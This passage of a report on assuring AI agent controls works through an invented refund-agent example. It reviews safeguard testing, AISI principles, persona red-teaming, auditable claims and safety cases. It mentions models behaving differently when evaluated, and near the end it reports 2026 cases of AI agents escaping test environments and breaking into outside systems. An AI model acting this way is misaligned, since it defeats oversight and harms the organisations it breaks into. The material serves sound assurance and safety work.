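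Kaur makes the general point that a clean test run puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless something links the test situations to the real ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical certificates for AI agents, likewise warns that such certificates hold only under assumptions that the audits do not test.

The gap can be partly measured. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 messages that real people sent to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. But the real messages came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble actual attacks, as their designers intended.

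EnvOS shows how misleading a clean run can be. It never accepted any of 26 damaged records. If those records had been a random sample of all possible damage, the upper bound on its error rate would have been 11%, but it accepted 31% of the next set of planted records.

For the refund agent, the retailer could take response times, amounts and email lengths from its customer service records and choose test conditions that cover the same ranges, with extra trials at the slowest response times.

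### When people or models adapt

The calculation also assumes a fixed failure rate, but the rate changes as people learn how the control works. Once a few customers discover that nobody reviews refunds below $200, more of them will ask for $190. The approval step will then stop far less than it did when it passed in the spring, even though it hasn't changed.

Kaur counts a hundred attempts to get past a safeguard as one trial if an expert bases each attempt on what the previous one revealed. A second trial would need a fresh start, for example with a different expert who has learned nothing from the first. So a retailer that hired one tester who adapts for a week could not use that tester's 299 attempts to claim a failure rate below 1%.

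Kaur notes that a model can also behave differently when it infers that someone is evaluating it. In that case, its good behaviour during the tests is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can rule out an attacker who leaves a system alone until it has passed and then interferes. The proof assumes that passing is final and that nobody inspects the system later. In Singh's simulations, monitoring that could withdraw approval reduced violations from 12 to about 4 in every 24 opportunities, although the system also completed fewer tasks.

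Repeating the same test more times would not help with any of this. The retailer would do better to spend that time looking for other routes to a payment, and to keep testing after launch.

### The UK guidance on misuse safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published a procedure for evaluating safeguards against people who try to get round them. It covers misuse safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from obtaining harmful information or actions from a model. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) sets out five steps:

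1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns each policy into something a safeguard must achieve. "Users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". The developer also names the people it is worried about and the assumptions it makes.
2. **Establish a safeguards plan.** The developer lists the safeguards it will use. System safeguards stop people who have access from obtaining harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep such people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the procedure.
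3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-teaming of single safeguards or of all of them together, tests on existing sets of prompts, and automated testing with AI. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** A safeguard that is strong enough at launch may not stay so, because people find new ways past it.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification, shows it to relevant third parties for criticism and possibly publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

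The post summarises a longer paper, AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

The first step is the most useful for a retailer. A rule such as "the payment system must hold every refund above $200 until an employee approves it" can go straight into a test plan, whereas "employees decide on large refunds" only describes an intention. The fourth step has also proved sensible. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that got past the safeguards of the best-defended systems, so a developer's test results from 2025 would have been out of date.

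The five steps don't specify how strong the evidence must be. AISI and researchers from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT addressed this in May 2025 in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer. The developer sets thresholds on measured effectiveness before making its decision. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses that estimate in a risk model to predict how much real misuse the safeguards would deter. After launch, the developer updates the estimate through continued testing or rewards for reporting weaknesses, and it strengthens its safeguards or changes the deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable.

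The effort needed to get past a safeguard is a better measure than its failure rate when the opponent can keep trying. A safeguard that an expert gets past after 200 hours has technically failed, but it may still deter nearly everyone. A prediction of risk based on effort is only as good as the risk model behind it. The published example shows how to make such an argument but doesn't test it on a real deployment.

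GovAI, a research organisation, writes that developers still have no shared way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. It recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way a model is offered, because they may differ between platforms. It also finds that current evaluations focus on safeguards in the model itself and do not fully cover access controls and monitoring. A retailer that evaluated its agent this way would test how the agent answers customers but might never try switching off the program that adds up hourly refunds.

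## What does reviewing a control from different people's viewpoints add?

A negative test can show that the payment system holds a $450 refund until someone approves it, but not whether the approver has what she needs to make the decision. In a persona review, the assessor looks for faults of that second kind by picking several people with different relationships to a control and working through it from each person's position.

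### Five people and one approval step

A persona is a short description of one such person. To be useful for judging a control, it needs a goal, a level of knowledge, a time limit and a list of what the person can see or change. For the refund agent's approval step, a working set of five might look like this (the details are invented):

| Person | Goal | Knowledge | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
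| Approver on the night shift | Clear the queue without paying wrong refunds | The refund rules | 90 requests an hour | The amount and order number, but not the customer's email |
| Operator (the on-call employee) | Keep refunds working overnight | How to stop the agent | 15 minutes from the first warning | The stop control, but not the approval queue |
| Customer with a leaking espresso machine | Get her $450 back | Nothing about the approval step | A few days | Email only |
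| Investigator | Find out why a refund went out | Nothing about the case | Two hours | The records |
| Misuser (a customer who is owed nothing) | Collect a refund anyway | Roughly how the process works | As long as he likes | Email only |

The customer is easy to leave out because she never uses the approval screen. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University have experts fill in a worksheet listing an AI system's direct and indirect users before anyone writes a test scenario. Their examples come from banking, but the worksheet would also suit a retailer.

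The approver gets 90 requests an hour, which leaves her 40 seconds for each. Without the email or the order details, she can't tell whether a machine is really leaking. She can judge only the amount, which the payment system has already compared with 200. Having her in the process meets the retailer's policy, but she adds almost nothing. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can do 30 an hour, and the retailer needs three approvers instead of one.

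A reviewer who takes the customer's viewpoint can find a different fault. Nobody tells her that her refund is waiting for approval, so she writes again the next morning, and the agent may open a second request for the same machine. The on-call employee can't see the approval queue and would learn of a backlog only when customers complained. The investigator can find out who approved a refund, but not what was on the approver's screen at the time.

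To fix this, the screen should show the approver the price paid and the warehouse's entry for the returned machine, as well as the customer's email. A misuser writes the email himself and can make it as touching as he likes, but he can't write the other two records. An assessor who had considered only the approver's viewpoint would probably have added just the email.

These are all suspicions until someone checks them. The approval screen takes a minute to look at, and a test for the duplicate request belongs in the negative test plan.

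### Stepping through the screen

Software interface designers use a related method called the cognitive walkthrough. An evaluator goes through one task in the interface, action by action, and considers at each step whether a new user would try to do the right thing, notice the button for it, understand what the button does, and see afterwards that it worked. One evaluator can do this alone, whereas a scenario walkthrough needs the staff in the room.

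Suppose the evaluator tries to refuse a refund. Approving takes one click, while refusing opens a form with four required fields and takes half a minute. An approver with 40 seconds per request therefore has a strong incentive to approve. The screen then moves to the next request without confirming the choice, so an approver who clicked the wrong button might never know.

The evaluator has found two likely problems with the screen. How often real approvers would be caught by them is a guess.

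### Readers with different jobs to do

The best-tested method similar to persona review is perspective-based reading, which software engineers developed in the 1990s to find faults in requirements documents (descriptions of what a program must do). Each reader takes the position of someone who will use the document, usually a designer, a tester or a user of the finished program. The designer must sketch a design, the tester must draft tests for each requirement, and the user must write a manual. A tester who can't write a test for a requirement has probably found a fault in it.

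In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tried this on software professionals at NASA, 12 in 1994 and 14 in 1995. Participants first searched two documents for faults in their usual way. Two days later, they learned one perspective and searched two more. Each document contained 15 to 29 planted faults. Two documents covered general subjects (a cash machine and a parking garage), and two came from NASA's flight software.

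The participants worked alone. The researchers then formed every possible team of three on paper and counted the faults that at least one member had found. The averages were:

| Documents and year | Usual technique | Three perspectives | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1994 | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| NASA, 1994 | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| General, 1995 | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| NASA, 1995 | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

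The p-values come from reshuffling the readers between the experiment's two groups. For the general documents in 1995, the 14 readers could be divided in 3,003 ways, and only one of these gave the new method a bigger advantage than the real division did. The advantage is therefore hard to attribute to luck. Basili and colleagues acknowledge that practice could still explain part of it, because everyone used the new method second and no group used the usual technique on both days.

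It is also unclear how much of the gain came from having *different* viewpoints. In 1995, individual readers of the general documents found 32% of the faults with a perspective and 25% without one. A single reader has only one perspective, so variety can't explain that improvement. The perspectives also overlapped. Those who read the cash machine document as designers that year found 11 faults between them, and the testers and users had both missed only two of these.

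Another set of experiments suggests that giving reviewers specific faults to look for matters more than giving them a viewpoint. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta gave each reader a class of fault to look for, such as inconsistent data types, and a procedure for finding it, but didn't ask anyone to adopt another person's viewpoint. Among 18 professionals at Lucent Technologies, the share of faults found rose from 21% with older methods to 38%. In an earlier test of 48 graduate students by Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, it rose from 35% to 51%. Giving everyone the same general checklist worked no better than letting them read as they pleased.

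In *Are the perspectives really different*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) assigned 30 graduate students to the designer's, tester's or user's perspective, ten to each, and found no significant difference in how many faults the groups detected or which ones. They also ran a simulation to check that 30 people were enough to reveal fairly small differences. They suggest that combining perspectives may cover no more than reading from one.

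The overall evidence is mixed. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading*, combined the available experiments on teams. For requirements documents, teams using perspectives did better than teams reading without a method but worse than teams using checklists. He also found strong signs of researcher bias, so the more enthusiastic results should be discounted somewhat. The checklist result conflicts with Porter and Votta, who had found checklists useless. Differences in checklist quality may partly explain this.

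None of these experiments involved AI controls. Viewpoints may matter more for AI controls, because the experimenters gave every reader the same document, while the approver, the customer and the investigator each see a different part of the refund system. Nobody seems to have tested this. The safest lesson from the experiments is that each reader should have a specific task. For example, an assessor acting as the approver should have to decide ten sample refunds using only the approval screen, and would notice the missing email by the second refund.

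The same results are a reason against using a long list of personas. *IACDM* (2026), a method for developing software with AI, has a language model criticise a design through up to 19 specialised "lenses". The paper cites Regnell and colleagues and concedes that if human readers' perspectives weren't separable, there is no prior reason to expect a model's 19 lenses to be.

### A reviewer who is not a programmer

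Asking an engineer to imagine a different background is easier than finding someone who has it. A small experiment from June 2026 hints at what a person with a different background can add. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, had a quality-assurance engineer who was not an expert coder read five files from AI agent projects. Most of the files governed what an agent was permitted to do. The engineer noted eight problems. Kwon then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the same files, once with a detailed review procedure and once with a simple request to find faults.

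Both AI reviews missed the same three problems in every repeat: a document that broke off in the middle, inconsistent formatting, and placeholders that kept the example code from running. The model checked for errors in logic and security, and apparently didn't count an unfinished document as a fault.

This comparison can't show that the engineer was the better reviewer. The answer key was the engineer's own list, so the engineer scored eight out of eight by definition. The AI reviews each reported more than 40 findings, most of which were not on that list. Kwon also discloses that the engineer was not independent of the author's team. Still, an unfinished instruction document is a real fault, and the three problems that every repeat of the AI review missed are enough to justify inviting one person from outside engineering.

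The experiment provides no evidence that a more elaborate prompt makes up for a person's absence. The detailed procedure seemed to help at first, fully identifying two of the eight problems while the simple request fully identified none. But when Kwon repeated the comparison in separate sessions with a grader who didn't know which review was which, the scores were 6 and 5 out of 24. Kwon also mentions a panel of three AI personas that raised coverage from 57% to 84%, but the details are in an unpublished companion paper. The panel was compared with a single review session, so the gain may have come from the extra reading.

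### The customer who is owed nothing

Security engineers use the name "persona non grata" for an invented person who wants to misuse a system. To describe this person, the team has to decide what he wants and what he can access. For the refund agent, he might be a customer with several email accounts and a few free hours, or an employee who approves refunds for his cousin. The approval step wouldn't stop the employee, and a team that considers only outsiders would miss him.

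Language models can produce such characters by the hundred. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, added personas to an automated red-teaming program, which rewrites test prompts to see whether a model will give an unsafe answer. Some personas were experts with a motive and relevant skills. Others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The results are averages over six models, the newest of them Gemini 2.5 Pro:

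| Personas | Unsafe answers obtained | Diversity of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One fixed expert (the more successful of two) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| One fixed ordinary user (two tried) | 14.3% and 13.3% | 0.565 and 0.633 |
| Experts invented to suit each prompt | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users invented to suit each prompt | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Using a fixed expert persona drew more unsafe answers than using no persona, but it made the prompts slightly more alike because they all came from the same character. Fixed ordinary-user personas did slightly worse than no persona. Inventing a new expert for each prompt drew more unsafe answers and made the prompts more varied. But the diversity score only measures how few words the prompts share, so prompts that repeat the same few ideas in different words can still score high.

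Deng and colleagues suggest that motives and skills are what make a persona effective, while details such as age, job and family mainly vary the language. If that is right, the retailer should focus on what the misuser wants and can reach, and doesn't need to invent details of his personal life. They also warn that their personas fall far short of real people's experience and can be stereotypical. A team could easily base its imagined fraudster on its own prejudices, then design controls that make honest customers who fit the same description wait longer.

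They also watched 11 professional testers write their own personas. All but one wrote about themselves at some point, and those writing in the first person were more reluctant to pursue harmful requests. One said that writing "I" felt too close. The testers also found some of the AI's less realistic suggestions useful, because they pointed to approaches the testers wouldn't have tried. An unrealistic persona can still lead to a real fault, provided that someone tests for it.

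### Simulated customers

Realism matters much more when a simulated person's success counts as evidence that real people will succeed. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this inference on retail customer service tasks, such as returning an order. A service agent running on GPT-4o helped customers who were either simulated by a language model or real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 participants, with four tasks each.

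On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. Part of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty using the same five simulated runs per task, and an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes.

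That problem doesn't affect the comparison between groups of real people. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. A single simulated customer can't represent both dialect groups, and the simulated success rates were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for the African American Vernacular English speakers. The simulation was also a poor match for younger Indian participants.

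The simulated customers were more polite than the real ones and asked more questions. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer also raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. These are old models, and newer ones may play customers better, but a retailer would have to compare them with its own customers to find out.

Telling the model whom to imitate doesn't reliably solve this problem. Seshadri and colleagues note that earlier attempts to give models a social background had mixed results and sometimes relied on harmful stereotypes. The approver would be even harder to simulate, because a model told to act like a tired woman on the night shift can write that it is tired, but its attention doesn't fade during the shift.

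### When real people take part

If an assessor invents an approver who finds the screen clear, that reflects only the assessor's own opinion. The retailer has to watch people use a control before claiming that they can use it. Choong and colleagues recommend studies in which representative users carry out realistic tasks, with measures defined beforehand, though their own paper covers only the preparation of the scenarios.

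To test the approval step, the retailer could ask six of its night-shift approvers to handle 90 requests each in an hour on a copy of the system. Five of each person's requests would be refunds that should be refused. The approvers would know they were in a trial, but not how many bad requests to expect.

If the six approvers refuse only 12 of the 30 bad refund requests, the step isn't ready, and their comments about the screen should help explain why. If they refuse 29, the retailer can claim that these six people catch nearly all such requests for an hour when they use this screen and work at this pace. It would need separate trials to test approvers in the seventh hour of a shift and to test newly hired approvers.

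## What may a team claim from the results?

Suppose the retailer has used all five methods and repaired the faults they revealed. The head of customer service wants to write in the launch document that "a human approves all large refunds". Before anyone can check that claim against the evidence, she has to specify what amount counts as large, which period and version of the agent the claim covers, and whether an approval counts if it arrives after the payment.

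### Writing a claim that someone can check

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable if the team specifies four things before reaching any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim (and who writes each one), and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a log. For the refund claim, the four entries might be:

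| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Refund policy, version 4: a signed-in employee approves the amount for that order before any refund above $200 leaves the account |
| Actions and period | Every payment above $200 from the account that only refund agent 2.4 uses, 1–30 September |
| Records and writers | The account statement (written by the bank), the approval log (written by the approval service, which the agent cannot alter) and the agent's own log |
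| Decision rule | Supported if every such payment on the statement has an earlier approval for the same order and amount; contradicted if one has none and the approval log is complete; otherwise undecidable |

The head of customer service could then write: "From 1 to 30 September, an employee approved each of refund agent 2.4's bank refunds above $200 before payment, as version 4 of the refund policy requires."

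This claim is much narrower than the original. It leaves out store credit, which never appears on a bank statement, and the customer who collects nine refunds of $190. Zhao's example narrows in the same way. A firm states that "a person approves every external email", but the auditable version covers only emails with attachments sent in March, and it lets one approval cover a batch. If the retailer publishes the original claim after checking only the narrower one, it has no evidence for the cases left out.

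Even complete records would not show whether the approver understood the request. Zhao says no log can show this, so the retailer needs the trial with real approvers to test it.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

A single unapproved payment contradicts the refund claim if the approval log is complete. If the approval service lost an hour of its log, a payment that appears unapproved may have been approved during that hour. Zhao would then call the payment undecidable, name the missing record and report the lost log as a separate fault.

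Supporting the claim is harder, because the team must also rule out unrecorded payments. Zhao proves this in a simple model where the agent and its team may omit actions from their records but never invent them, and outside record-keepers are always accurate. In one version of September, an employee approved every large payment. In another, the agent also made one unapproved payment and left it out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same records in both cases and must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". An auditor who also has the bank statement can tell the cases apart, because the extra payment appears on it.

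Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. An agent's software kept a log about itself, and a hash chain over that log caught none of them. A log kept outside the software caught all 28.

The proof depends heavily on the accuracy of the outside record-keepers. Zhao has not tested the method on real claims, and the worked example uses invented records.

A team that reports only an overall test score can hide poor results on some data sources, so Zhao recommends giving the score for each source next to that of a trivial method. In Zhao's example, one set of rules for flagging agents with more access than their tasks require scored 0.654 overall on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower the score. Scores for single sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of the six, the rules did slightly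 worse than flagging everything.

### Which method bears on which claim?

The refund claim concerns one month of payments. Readiness also requires the six claims about a control, and the five methods differ in how much they can contribute to each. The marks in the table are judgements of these differences, not measurements. "Can refute" means that the method may find a fault, but a clean result adds almost no support for the claim. Where a method gives weak or strong support, a fault still counts against the claim.

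| Method | Exists | Adequate design | Installed as designed | Works when needed | Usable records | Operators can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact review | Strong support | Weak support | Weak support | Can refute | Can refute | Can refute |
| Scenario walkthrough | Weak support | Weak support | Can refute | Can refute | Can refute | Weak support |
| Reconstruction | Weak support | Can refute | Can refute | Weak support | Strong support | Can refute |
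| Negative tests, once run | Strong support | Weak support | Weak support | Strong support | Weak support | Weak support |
| Persona review | No bearing | Can refute | No bearing | No bearing | Can refute | Strong support, but only with real operators |

The reasons for the strong marks are:

- **Artifact review, exists:** the assessor can open the running system and find the approval step there.
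- **Negative tests, exists:** if the payment system holds a refund, and pays it once the team removes the approval step, then the step must have caused the hold.
- **Negative tests, works when needed:** the team creates the dangerous event and reads the result from a record that the agent can't write. The support covers only the conditions tested.
- **Reconstruction, usable records:** the claim is that a stranger can work out what happened, and a stranger has just done it. The support is strong only if the cases included difficult ones.
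- **Persona review, operators can use it:** real approvers have made real decisions at a realistic pace.

No method strongly supports the claim that a design is adequate, because the design may fail in a situation nobody has imagined. The best available evidence is that several people with different knowledge have looked for such a situation and not found one.

No method has a strong mark for installation either, but two methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. Reading the live settings misses undocumented behaviour. Testing may reveal it, but is usually done on a copy of the system. If the assessor confirms that the copy runs the same code with the same settings as the live system, the test results are much stronger evidence about the live system.

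### Safety cases and unresolved doubts

A team can combine evidence from several methods in a safety case, like the one DeepMind published on scheming. The team starts from the claim that the system is acceptably safe, divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each of them, and gives a reason for every step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that car makers, hospitals and others have since adopted them.

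For the refund agent, the top claim might be that it will rarely pay a wrong refund above $200. One supporting claim is that the payment system holds every refund above $200 for approval, and the evidence is the live settings and the negative tests. Another is that the approvers refuse nearly all the wrong ones, and the evidence is the trial with the night shift. Both supporting claims depend on conditions, such as the staging environment behaving like the live system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, list such conditions separately because they are often the main source of remaining doubt.

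Safety engineers call a specific doubt about the argument a "defeater". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a $450 refund that was paid from the test account without approval. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the approval service in staging always answers within five seconds, the team can learn little from the clean tests about a busy afternoon, when the service may respond more slowly.

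Bloomfield and Rushby allow a team to accept an unresolved doubt only if the risk it carries is below a threshold. A doubt above the threshold blocks the claim until the team removes or reduces it. Minor doubts can also add up, so a team might be able to accept ten but not a hundred.

Suppose nobody knows what the payment system does when the approval service returns an error. The retailer could test this case or reprogram the payment system to hold every refund after an error. It could also exclude errors from the claim, but then it has to keep the agent from paying refunds while errors occur, because rewording the claim doesn't change what the system does.

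Some engineers keep count of the doubts they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 8|10 means the team has resolved eight of ten doubts. The count doesn't show how much each doubt matters, so a safety case at 9|10 is worse than one at 7|10 if its single open doubt is whether the approval step works at all.

Confidence in a safety case can be much lower than confidence in each of its parts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of an argument that an AI system would not add unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to be true. If the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence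 in the whole fragment would be only about 70%.

They also estimated the probability that a developer could take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the estimate. In their version, the developer had to detect a new kind of attack (48%), then revise the safety case (81%), then take the system offline (56%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 22%. The retailer's stop control also depends on a chain of steps, from the first warning to the last queued refund, so even a good stop button won't help if the warning never comes.

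Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI tend to come only at the end of development, when they argue that tests found nothing dangerous. They write that in aviation, an engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests are one part of the argument. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only rubber-stamps a decision. The retailer can't redesign the model it buys, but it can start its safety case before choosing the agent's tools and limits, while it can still change the design if a doubt arises.

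### When two methods agree

If an artifact review and a round of tests find the same fault, the team can be fairly sure it exists. If neither finds a fault, the team can easily conclude too much from that.

Suppose that each method misses a given fault with probability 0.2. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Now suppose that the tests miss 60% of the faults that the review missed. The probability becomes:

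0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

Three times as many faults now escape both methods, but the tests may be no worse overall than before. If they miss only 10% of the faults that the review found, their total miss rate is still 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. A team that knew only each method's overall miss rate could not tell which case it was in.

Methods that rely on the same sources tend to miss the same problems. For example, the reviewer and the test planner may both have read in a design document that the approval service will answer within five seconds. Neither would then consider a slower answer.

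Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculate what a second line of evidence is worth when its assumptions are uncertain. In their example, each line would justify 90% confidence if its assumption were true, and the expert is 90% sure of each assumption. They cautiously treat the claim as false if no valid assumption supports it, so one line gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With two lines, the formula is:

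confidence = 0.9 × (1 − probability that both assumptions are false)

| Probability that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two lines |
|---|---|
| 10% (if one is false, so is the other) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (the figure if they were independent) | 89.1% |
| 0.5% (each tends to hold where the other fails) | 89.55% |

In the first row, the second line of evidence adds nothing. Running more of the same tests also helps only up to a point. If the retailer is 90% sure that its staging environment resembles the live system, then by the same cautious reasoning, even thousands of clean tests can't justify more than 90% confidence.

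Bloomfield and Littlewood expect such doubts to go together in practice, because discovering that one assumption is false suggests the team doesn't understand the system well. They cite a study that found physicists were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of measured constants such as the speed of light, even though many people in many countries were checking. They see more promise in choosing a second line of evidence specifically to address the known weakness of the first, although they admit this may require more evidence.

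In a more recent calculation, Bloomfield and Rushby combine 95% confidence from testing with 90% from an automated analysis of the code. If the two are independent, the remaining doubts multiply (5% × 10% = 0.5%), and confidence rises to 99.5%. If an expert is only 90% sure that the methods are different enough, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from either method alone.

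That figure is lower than the one from testing alone, which seems too harsh. The multiplication treats the whole argument as worthless if the methods overlap. For evidence that overlaps heavily, the same report suggests using the higher of the two figures, here 95%, which is a better guide. A team that can't show its methods are independent should give the second one little or no credit. This approach still assumes that a second good result never casts doubt on the first.

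### When good news lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an expert who must decide whether a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The expert has two lines of evidence. The first is a long series of tests without a failure, which depends on the "oracle", the program or person that judges whether each result is correct. The second is a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, which gives little assurance if the specification is wrong. The two doubts are connected, because a team that has misunderstood what the system should do may get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

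The results depend on what the expert believes beforehand. These three examples show the expert's confidence in the claim:

| Example | Proof alone | Tests alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second line helps | 88% | 88% | 95.5% |
| Tests add almost nothing to the proof | 67.018% | 70.759% | 67.025% |
| The proof lowers the confidence from tests | 96.59% | 99.96% | 96.71% |

In the second example, 19,921 tests without a failure add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the confidence from the proof.

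In the third example, the expert is 80% confident in the claim before seeing any evidence, and either result alone raises that confidence. But adding the successful proof to 10,006 clean tests lowers it by about three percentage points.

A proof can succeed because the software is flawless or because the specification is wrong. This expert thinks that even with a correct specification, there is only about a 1% chance that the software is flawless. In the model, a proof against a wrong specification is assumed to always succeed. A successful proof is therefore much more likely if the specification is wrong. It raises the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%, so the expert trusts the system less.

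Littlewood and Wright put more weight on the connection between the two doubts, because a long run without failures makes a faulty oracle slightly more likely, and with it a faulty specification. In this example, though, their figures show that this effect is tiny and most of the change comes from the proof.

They found the example by a numerical search and concede that some of its values look unrealistic, such as near-certainty at the start that the specification is correct. They don't say whether real experts would hold such beliefs. The example therefore shows that a result can be good enough to raise doubts, but not that teams should avoid a second method. If engineers expected the refund agent's first version to have several faults and it passes all 299 tests, someone should check that the test account had money in it.

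*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against pooling evidence that is valid under different conditions. For example, if the retailer tested payments on version 2.4 but watched approvers use the screen from version 2.2, it can't yet make a claim that combines the two results.

### Wording the verdict

A verdict should give the counts along with the conditions and the open doubts, because vague words and numbers alone can both mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather.

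According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, such a statement needs to specify what the system can do, under which conditions, which criteria it has met, on what evidence and assumptions, and which changes call for a restriction or a new evaluation. The three verdicts below apply these requirements to the refund agent's controls, using invented results.

The first is for the tool list:

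> The tool list of refund agent 2.4 is ready for use in customer service by email. The agent can use only the four tools listed on 1 October. The assessor tried all 31 other tools on the company network from the agent's account, and the system refused and recorded every attempt. When the assessor added a fifth tool to a copy of the list, the test detected it. This verdict does not cover misuse of the four permitted tools. It lapses if anyone changes the agent's account, the list or the tools on the network.

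This verdict can be unusually firm because there were only 31 other tools and the assessor could try them all. Nobody can try every possible refund request, so the approval step gets a more limited one:

> The approval step of refund agent 2.4 is ready within limits, for single bank refunds above $200 and at most 30 requests an hour for each approver. In 299 independent staging tests, with approval delays of up to ten minutes, the system paid no refund without approval. This supports a failure rate below 1% under those conditions, which meets the tolerance set before testing. In a one-hour trial at this pace, six approvers refused 29 of 30 wrong refunds. The verdict assumes that the live payment system behaves like the staging copy. It does not cover store credit or several smaller refunds to one customer. The agent may not pay refunds while the approval service reports errors. The verdict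 lapses if anyone changes the model, the instructions, the payment tools, the approval screen or the $200 limit.

The software should enforce those limits by capping the number of requests it sends an approver each hour and leaving the rest waiting. If the system can send an approver 90 requests an hour, the verdict will no longer apply to the retailer's use of it on the first busy evening.

The stop control has the least evidence:

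> The retailer has not shown that the stop control of refund agent 2.4 is ready to halt wrong refunds at night. One of the five on-call employees stopped the staging copy in six minutes, but nobody has timed the other four or tested whether a stop cancels refunds already in the queue. To change this verdict, the retailer must time the other four against the 15-minute limit and show from the bank statement that no queued refund goes out after a stop.

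If a test had shown queued refunds still going out, the right wording would be "not ready", followed by the fault, so that the operations manager would know the stop control needs a repair. "Not shown to be ready" means that he needs to arrange the missing tests, and that the control may turn out to work.

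## Would these methods have caught the control failures of 2026?

The refund agent's results are invented, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed real control failures in enough detail to test the methods against them. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that another OpenAI agent had broken into a website with statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

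All of this happened during evaluations, so the controls that failed were the ones around the tests:

| Test | What the developer believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking exercises | The environment had no internet access | It had a live internet connection |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation | The agents could not reach the internet or one another | They could do both through a service that supplied software packages |
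| OpenAI's research task on medicine spending | The agent would look up public figures (an inference, since OpenAI has said only that its models took unintended actions) | The agent broke into the website and read non-public files |

Any claim that a method would have caught one of these failures is a judgement made in hindsight, because nobody can rerun the events of 2026 with better checks.

### An offline environment with an internet connection

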